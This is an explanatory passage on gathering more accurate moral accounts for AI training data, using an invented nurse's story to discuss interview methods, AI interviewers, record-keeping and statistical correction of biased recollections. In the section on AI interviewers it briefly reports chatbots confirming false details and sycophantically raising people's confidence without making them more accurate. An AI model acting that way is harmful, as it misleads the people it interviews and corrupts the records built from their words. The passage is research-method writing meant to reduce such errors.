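The nurse's story could teach a model what it means to cover for a colleague even if she had invented all of it. It is also decent evidence of what she thinks today, but poor evidence of why nurses keep quiet. Even a perfectly accurate story would not help estimate how many nurses keep quiet, because those who spoke up did not tell their stories.

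Developers can't always separate these uses. Someone might collect ten thousand such stories only to teach a model what loyalty means, and reasonably decide not to check them for accuracy. But a model learns whatever patterns help it predict the text, so it may also learn the tellers' view of how nurses behave.

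## How to collect better accounts and correct the ones already collected

A developer who wants to learn why or how often nurses keep quiet needs better accounts than a forum can supply. Psychologists and police interviewers have methods for collecting them, and survey statisticians have a method for estimating the error in accounts already collected. Most of these methods are new to AI. Researchers have interviewed people for Moral Graph Elicitation and reworded AITA posts to test models, but nobody seems to have measured whether any method makes a moral dataset more accurate.

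The table lists the methods for collecting new accounts.

| Method | Main error it addresses | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Note made before the outcome | Hindsight | Predictions about public events |
| Phone prompts during the day | Forgetting, and choosing which events to tell | Everyday moral events |
| Cognitive interview | Omissions | Witnesses to staged or filmed events |
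| Open questions without feedback | Suggestion | Witness experiments, AI interviews with students |
| Thinking of another outcome | Hindsight | Scientific findings, sport, elections |
| Other party's account | One-sided omissions | Invented conflicts retold in a laboratory |
| Messages and records | Wrong facts and matters of degree | Staged events, games for money |
| Repeat interview | None directly, but it exposes contradictions | Memories of public events |

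### Notes made before the outcome

Hindsight can't change a number that someone has already written down. Suppose the nurse had spent two minutes with a phone app before the end of her shift. She could have rated the chance of harm from 0 to 100, listed the options she had considered and said what mattered most in her decision. The app would record the time and lock the entry. Two years later, an interviewer could ask her to recall the number before showing it to her. If she recalled 26 but had entered 11, the developer would have both her original belief and the size of the error in her recall. Fischhoff's test of predictions about President Nixon's trips had the same design.

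A note is less reliable as a record of her reasons, because she would write it after deciding, and in the experiments with swapped photographs people gave false reasons within moments of choosing. It would still record her stated reason before the outcome and two years of retelling could change it.

The main difficulty is that people rarely know in advance that they will face a moral choice. A developer would have to recruit people whose work often brings such choices, then wait for the outcomes. Writing things down may also change what people do. For example, a nurse who has just typed "11 per cent chance of harm" might decide to report her colleague after all.

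### Phone prompts during daily life

Prompting people at random times records choices that nobody planned for. For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled them on their smartphones five times a day, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., for three days. At each signal, participants said whether in the past hour they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act, or answered "none of the above". If they reported an act, they described it in their own words and rated emotions such as guilt and disgust.

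The median participant answered 80 per cent of the signals. The 13,240 responses included 3,828 moral or immoral events (28.9 per cent), divided fairly evenly between good acts and bad ones.

Participants reported events within an hour, so they had little time to forget or retell them. The "none of the above" answers may be even more valuable, because they show how much of ordinary life contains no moral event. A forum has no equivalent because it collects only the quarrels that people chose to post. A random signal also reaches people who would not have posted, such as a nurse who says "you forgot the dose" and thinks no more about it.

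The method can't show whether the reports were true, since nobody else observed the events. People reported doing good more often than doing wrong, which may be accurate or self-flattering. They can also ignore the phone while doing something shameful, so the reports may miss some wrongdoing.

Developers could adapt the method to record beliefs as well. The original survey asked about the past hour, by which time some people would have known how things had turned out. An extra question could ask whether the outcome is still unknown and, if so, how likely each result seems. At the rate Hofmann and colleagues found, 1,000 people would report about 3,060 events in three days. If one in ten of those was a choice of the person's own with an unknown outcome, the developer would have about 300 usable notes. (The one in ten is a guess.)

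### The cognitive interview

Most accounts will still come from people looking back, and their biggest fault is likely to be what they leave out. The psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help police get fuller accounts from witnesses. The original version has four instructions:

1. **Return to the scene.** The witness pictures the place, recalls sounds and smells, and thinks about how they felt.
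2. **Report everything.** The witness mentions every detail, even partial or seemingly trivial ones.
3. **Change the order.** The witness tells the event again from the end or from its most memorable moment.
4. **Change the viewpoint.** The witness describes what somebody else at the scene could have seen.

Later versions also advise the interviewer to put the witness at ease, let them do most of the talking, avoid interrupting, and base each question on what they have just said.

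In *The Cognitive Interview* (2010), Memon, Meissner and Fraser pooled 25 years of laboratory research. Cognitive interviews produced many more correct details than other interviews and slightly more incorrect ones, and older adults benefited more than younger ones. Most of the details the method adds are therefore true, but it doesn't remove errors. Suppose an ordinary interview yields 40 correct details and 6 wrong ones, and a cognitive interview yields 60 and 8. The share of correct details barely changes, from 87 to 88 per cent, but a reader has 20 more correct details to judge by, along with two more errors.

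That trade-off is a good one for moral narratives, because a forgotten fact can reverse a verdict. But the research mostly tested what witnesses remembered about events, so it is weaker evidence that the interview would recover the nurse's 11 per cent or her real reason. Petitmengin's interview about the moment of choice is closer to that purpose.

The instruction to change viewpoint needs the most care. If an interviewer asks what the colleague could see, the nurse may recall that a supervisor was standing nearby. She may also guess what her colleague was thinking, and the guess could later appear in a dataset as fact. The interviewer should either skip this step or label the answers that come from it.

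A cognitive interview takes longer than a questionnaire and requires a trained interviewer. Interviewing 10,000 people this way is expensive, so developers are likely to use software to conduct the interviews.

### Open questions from an AI interviewer

An AI interviewer can recover omitted details, but it can also create errors, as the police chatbot did when it confirmed false details. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that a chatbot can mislead people without being told to. A popular chatbot's default replies affected people much as confirming evidence would, making them more confident but no more accurate.

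An interviewer should thank people for an answer without saying whether it is right, insightful or understandable. Asking "What happened next?" is safer than saying "That must have been hard."

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Can AI interview?*, as the first direct comparison of AI and human interviewers. They randomly assigned university students to a text chat with an AI or a human about times when they had needed help with their studies, and analysed 41 interviews. Both interviewers had the same instructions, including to ask one question at a time, withhold judgement, avoid leading questions and respect a refusal to answer. The AI asked open questions that the researchers had written and made up only the follow-ups.

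The AI asked more than twice as many questions per interview and obtained about 65 per cent more text. Two raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 for specificity and found no clear difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a gap of up to three-quarters of a point. Nobody could check the students' accounts against what had happened, so the experiment did not measure accuracy.

The rule against leading questions is harder to follow than it looks. In a sample conversation from Guven and colleagues, someone guesses that they were about 20 when they first thought about the green transition. The chatbot asks what "specific event or experience" at that age led them to it. There may have been no such event, but the question could lead the person to come up with one.

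Asking everybody the same questions would reduce this risk, perhaps with little loss of predictive accuracy. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had an AI interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then tested whether another model could use the transcripts to predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. The model predicted 40.0 per cent of answers correctly with the full transcript and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Always choosing the most common answer scored 40.7 per cent. For the 26 people who answered both kinds of follow-up question, the model predicted 40.2 per cent correctly from transcripts with follow-ups tailored to the person and 39.4 per cent from transcripts with four fixed follow-ups.

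Su and colleagues measured predictions about hypothetical choices, so tailored questions may still draw out memories better. But their result is a reason not to treat a long, detailed interview as evidence of how someone decides.

Changes to the interviewer can also introduce errors. Su and colleagues had to replace their interviewing model between their two groups of participants because its developer had withdrawn it. If one model tends to suggest guilt and its replacement doesn't, the two halves of a dataset will differ for reasons unrelated to the people in it. Guven and colleagues avoided this problem by running a small model on their own computers, where nobody else could update or remove it. A developer could also test an interviewing model on simulated people before using it. *InterviewPlayground* has a setting that controls how many of a simulated person's memories are sensitive,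 which would help show whether an interviewer pushes too hard for private ones.

### Where thinking of another outcome helps

An interviewer can also ask people to imagine that things had turned out differently. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review tests of this technique, known as "consider the opposite". In one, people judged how likely a scientific finding was to hold up in new data. Those who first explained both why it might hold up and why it might not showed less hindsight bias. Similar instructions have reduced overconfidence, reliance on an arbitrary first number, and the tendency to judge studies less critically when they support one's own views.

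The other possibility has to be believable. In an experiment about which personality traits make a good firefighter, people judged the evidence more accurately after explaining two possible relationships instead of one. The benefit disappeared when the second explanation was implausible.

Asking for too many alternatives increases hindsight bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but those who listed ten showed more than usual. Listing ten was difficult, and people presumably took the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have gone any other way. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports the same pattern with 4 and 12 thoughts about a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election. The increase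 disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

An interviewer should therefore ask the nurse for only one or two ways the night might have ended safely. Her answer still needs caution, because Axt and To raise the possibility that the technique works by making people uncertain, which moves their answers towards the middle of the scale. That would help a nurse who wrongly remembers being 90 per cent sure of harm, but it would mislead one who correctly remembers being 11 per cent sure. The experiments also concerned public events and general knowledge, not memories of a person's own moral choice. The safest procedure is to record her first recollection, then ask about other outcomes, and store the second answer separately.

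### The other person, the records and a second interview

Tellers can't report facts they never knew, so those facts have to come from other people or from records. The nurse's colleague might remember checking the dose earlier, and there might be a record of it in the ward log.

To collect paired accounts, a researcher interviews both people separately, with the same questions, before either sees what the other said. The researcher should then compare the accounts claim by claim. If the colleague also says she skipped the check, that is strong evidence, because the admission is against her own interest. If both say the ward was short of staff, their agreement is weaker evidence, because the excuse suits them both. Where they disagree, the researcher should store both versions rather than combine them into a compromise.

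None of the AI datasets described so far contains genuine pairs, since the reversed stories in ELEPHANT are only rewrites.

Messages and official records can settle matters of degree. A rota can show how long a nurse's colleague had been working, and bank statements can show how much somebody lent a friend. Messages may also show what somebody believed at the time. If the nurse texted her sister that night, "she skipped a check but it'll be fine", the text is better evidence of what she expected than anything she says two years later. But people who choose which messages to hand over can leave out the unflattering ones. Researchers should agree on the period and the conversation before hearing the story, and should ask for everything within those limits.

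Repeat interviews are easier than checking an account against documents or other people, but they can only expose contradictions, not confirm that a story is true. Pressing someone repeatedly can also create false memories, so a second interviewer should start with an open-ended request for the whole story and should not read the first version aloud.

### A record with separate fields

Checks are of little use if the dataset has no place to record the results. A typical moral dataset stores a block of text and a verdict, so a developer can't tell a confirmed fact from a doubtful one. If the dataset stored the four claims separately, each with its own evidence, a developer could use the event report and ignore an unreliable belief report.

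Here is an invented record for the nurse.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Date of event | November 2024, night shift | Ward log |
| Date of account | November 2026, a delay of 24 months | Interview file |
| Earlier tellings | About five, one of them to a manager | Her estimate |
| Outcome | Patient came to harm; she knew this when interviewed | Hospital file |
| Event: missed check | "I saw a colleague skip the dose check" | Log has no entry for the check |
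| Event: no report | "I didn't report her" | Incident system has no report from her |
| Event: colleague's state | "She was exhausted" | Rota puts her in her eleventh hour; nobody has interviewed her |
| Belief | "I thought nothing was likely to come of it"; gave 18% when asked for a number | None from the time |
| Reason | Didn't want to get a tired colleague into trouble; when asked what else she considered, mentioned the colleague's temper | None |
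| Teller's verdict | "I should have spoken up" | Given with the outcome known |
| Readers' verdict | 31 of 40 cleared her | They read her story, including the outcome, but not the rota |
| Interviewer | A person, using fixed opening questions; the nurse was first to say "exhausted" | Transcript |
| Permission | Nurse agreed to research use; colleague not yet asked | Signed form |

She never wrote down her original figure of 11 per cent, so it can't be recovered from the record. But the record does show developers that she recalled the 18 per cent two years later, when she already knew the outcome.

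Her colleague's exhaustion appears twice, as a fact and as part of her reason. The rota supports the fact but can't show that it influenced her. If a later check found that the colleague had just come back from a week's holiday, the developer could correct the fact and treat the reason with more suspicion.

Researchers could divide existing posts in the same way, and a language model could write the first draft. Most entries under "evidence" would be blank and should stay that way. The model should copy the teller's words, since a paraphrase can easily drop an "I think" or a "maybe".

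Whoever sorts the text should also avoid hindsight. Su and colleagues searched their transcripts for evidence in two ways. In one, they told the AI auditor which answer the participant had given. In the other, they gave it only the transcript and the question, so the answer could not influence what it counted as evidence. People building a moral dataset could likewise hide the ending from whoever classifies the belief report, but this would be difficult when the report gives the ending away, as in "I never imagined he'd end up in intensive care".

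### Rewriting stories to find fragile verdicts

When nobody can check the accounts, a researcher can at least find out which verdicts depend on how the teller wrote the story. A model retells each story, for example in the third person, and other models judge the new version. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used this procedure on AITA posts, and it is the only method in this section that researchers have already applied to a large collection of moral narratives.

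In their study, 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas had stable verdicts when the researchers changed trivial details but not when they changed the point of view. Across all the rewrites, verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for verdicts that blamed the other party.

Developers can screen posts with less work by asking a model about each original post several times. The less consistent a model's answers were, the more likely its verdict was to flip after a rewrite, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 for the four models. These correlations are too weak for screening to replace the rewriting test, but it would help developers decide which posts to test first.

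For the test to be fair, the question must stay the same across versions, and a person should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals. Even then, a stable verdict can be wrong. If the nurse forgot two earlier missed checks, every rewrite of her story will omit them too. It is better to flag fragile stories than to delete them, because deleting them would remove the close disputes.

### Correcting an average from a verified subset

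A developer with 10,000 unchecked accounts can't work out their shared bias from the accounts alone, but comparing a few hundred of them with records or other witnesses may be enough to estimate it. The accounts checked this way are the *verified subset*. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out the calculation for a scientist who has many predictions from a machine-learning system and a few real measurements. People's recollections can take the place of the predictions.

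Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. It is

corrected average = (1/*N*) Σ *r*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ (*r*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)

The first sum covers all *N* accounts, and *r*ᵢ is the value reported in each. The second covers the *n* checked accounts, and *t*ⱼ is the true value found by checking. The developer takes the mean reported value across all accounts and subtracts the mean error in the checked ones.

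Suppose 10,000 nurses who saw a missed check recall how likely harm seemed, and their answers average 26.0 per cent. For 200 of them, chosen at random, the researchers have a note written before the outcome. These 200 recall an average of 25.7 per cent, but their notes average 11.1, so their mean error is 14.6 points. The corrected average is

26.0 − 14.6 = 11.4 per cent

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a margin of error. For 95 per cent confidence it is

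1.96 × √(*s*ₑ²/*n* + *s*ᵣ²/*N*)

where *s*ₑ is the standard deviation of the errors (a measure of how much they vary) and *s*ᵣ is that of the recollections. If these are 10 and 19 points, the margin is about 1.4 points. Using the 200 notes alone, with a standard deviation of 16 points, would give a margin of 2.2. The 9,800 unchecked accounts therefore do add information, even though they are badly biased.

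The recollections help only if they are related to what people really thought. If the errors had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin would be 3.5, and the developer would do better to ignore the recollections and average the notes. Mozer describes a version of the formula that guards against this by giving the unchecked data a weight that falls towards zero as the data become less informative.

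The same calculation works for yes-or-no questions, including readers' verdicts. Suppose readers clear the teller in 65 per cent of all the stories. The researchers then pick 200 stories at random and show them to a second group of readers, along with everything the records and the other party added. The original readers cleared 66 per cent of these 200 tellers, and the better-informed readers clear 56 per cent, which is 10 percentage points lower. The corrected figure for the whole collection is therefore 65 − 10 = 55 per cent.

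This method corrects an average but not the individual accounts. Subtracting 14.6 points from every nurse's recollection, for example, would turn an answer of 10 per cent into an impossible minus 4.6 per cent. The method is therefore better suited to estimating how people behave, or to correcting a test score, than to repairing the text a model learns from. It also requires a subset of accounts with verified true values. Nobody has a record of the nurses' real reasons, so the method cannot be used to estimate how often kindness was an excuse.

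### When groups make different errors

Applying the same correction to every account can mislead when the errors differ between groups. Suppose several nurses each put their patient's risk of harm at 11 per cent, and half of them had a patient who was later harmed. Hindsight makes those nurses recall an estimate of 26 per cent and the others recall 10 per cent.

| | Patient harmed | Patient unharmed | Difference |
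|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Recalled average | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| After one shared correction of 7 | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| After separate corrections of 15 and −1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Applying the same correction to every account makes the overall average right, but a researcher would still wrongly conclude that the nurses whose patients came to harm had knowingly taken a bigger risk. Mozer shows that this kind of error depends only on how much the groups' errors differ, so checking more accounts does not shrink it. The developer has to estimate a separate correction for each group.

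Correcting each group separately requires enough checked accounts in every group, which soon becomes expensive. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, deal with small groups by pulling each uncertain estimate towards the value predicted from the other groups. This improved their estimates on an AI benchmark and on people's ratings of chatbot conversations, but it can hide a group that really is unusual.

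A random sample may also contain few of the errors that matter. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13 per cent of postings have some feature, and a language model misses it in 55 per cent of those. A random check of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses. The paper recommends checking more postings where misses are likely, and hiding the outcome from the checkers.

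For moral narratives, the equivalent of a miss is an omitted fact that would reverse the verdict. If 4 per cent of stories omit such a fact, a random check of 200 will find about eight of them. A developer might check more of the stories in which the teller says little about what happened beforehand. To keep the estimate fair, the developer would then weight each checked story by one divided by its chance of selection, so a story with a 1 in 10 chance counts five times as much as one with a 1 in 2 chance.

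### When checkable events are unusual ones

The correction assumes that the checked accounts resemble the rest. Researchers can easily arrange this when they can check any account they draw at random. But many moral choices, such as breaking a promise over dinner, leave no record to check, unlike a missed dose check, which leaves a gap in a log.

Events with records probably differ from events without them in ways that affect the errors in people's accounts. A serious outcome often leads to an investigation, which creates documents but also gives people more information that can distort their memory of what they knew at the time. But people who know that a record exists may be more careful, or may reread their messages before the interview. So the bias in checked accounts could be larger or smaller than in unchecked ones.

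Checking more of the same kind of account won't help. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with conversations in which users had rated every chatbot response, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as others, then treated the samples as random. The estimate stayed biased however large the sample, and the 95 per cent margins of error contained the true average much less than 95 per cent of the time. The correction formula does not fix either problem.

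A developer should therefore draw the random sample first and try to check every account in it, instead of starting with the accounts that come with evidence. Some accounts will be impossible to check, but the developer can still estimate how much uncertainty they add. Suppose researchers draw 200 accounts and can check 120, which have a mean error of 15 percentage points. If the mean error in the other 80 could be anywhere from 0 to 30 points, the mean for all 200 lies between 9 and 21. An average recollection of 26 per cent would then correct to between 5 and 17 per cent, a wide range that still excludes the original figure.

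A better solution is to create the records in advance. Researchers can use phone prompts to ask people about choices whose outcomes are still unknown. The answers provide dated notes on ordinary events, including ones that come to nothing. If researchers ask for the full story a year later, they can use the notes to check what people say they believed at the time, which gives them a verified subset for beliefs. As far as is known, no one has tried this design. It would miss people who won't keep an app on their phones, but it would depend much less on which events happen to produce paperwork.

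### The people in someone else's story

Every check on the nurse's story involves her colleague and her patient, neither of whom volunteered to take part. All participants in the study by Su and colleagues agreed to have their transcripts released with identifying details removed, but a participant can't give that permission for a former partner or manager who appears in the story.

Removing names may not be enough to hide who an account describes. Anyone who worked on the ward could recognise the colleague from the month, the missed check and the injured patient. The details that make an account easier to verify also make it easier to trace. One compromise is to keep a full version within a small team and publish another that gives the year instead of the month and is marked "confirmed by a record" without reproducing the record. If the team alters a fact to disguise someone, readers should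 vote on the altered version, since a changed age or job could change their verdict.

Paired accounts raise another difficulty. When researchers contact the colleague, she learns that the nurse has been talking about her. The teller should decide whether to pass on an invitation, and the other person should be free to refuse. If there has been violence or a threat of it, researchers should make no contact at all. Researchers usually can't find the other person in an anonymous forum post without first identifying the teller, so paired accounts are realistic only for new collections.

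Confidentiality also depends on who runs the software. Guven and colleagues point out that interviewing through a commercial model means sending personal stories to an outside company, which requires a formal agreement under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They ran their own model on computers they controlled. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes a platform for AI interviews, also lists weak control over data among the drawbacks of existing systems.

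Researchers can't promise complete secrecy. A hospital or a court may be entitled to learn about a missed check that injured a patient, and participants need to hear this before they begin, because promising them too much puts them at risk. Some will then leave out the worst part of the story, and accounts will be more guarded when a developer can promise very little. Verifying a subset of the accounts may not reveal this, because the people with the most to hide are the least likely to let anyone check theirs.
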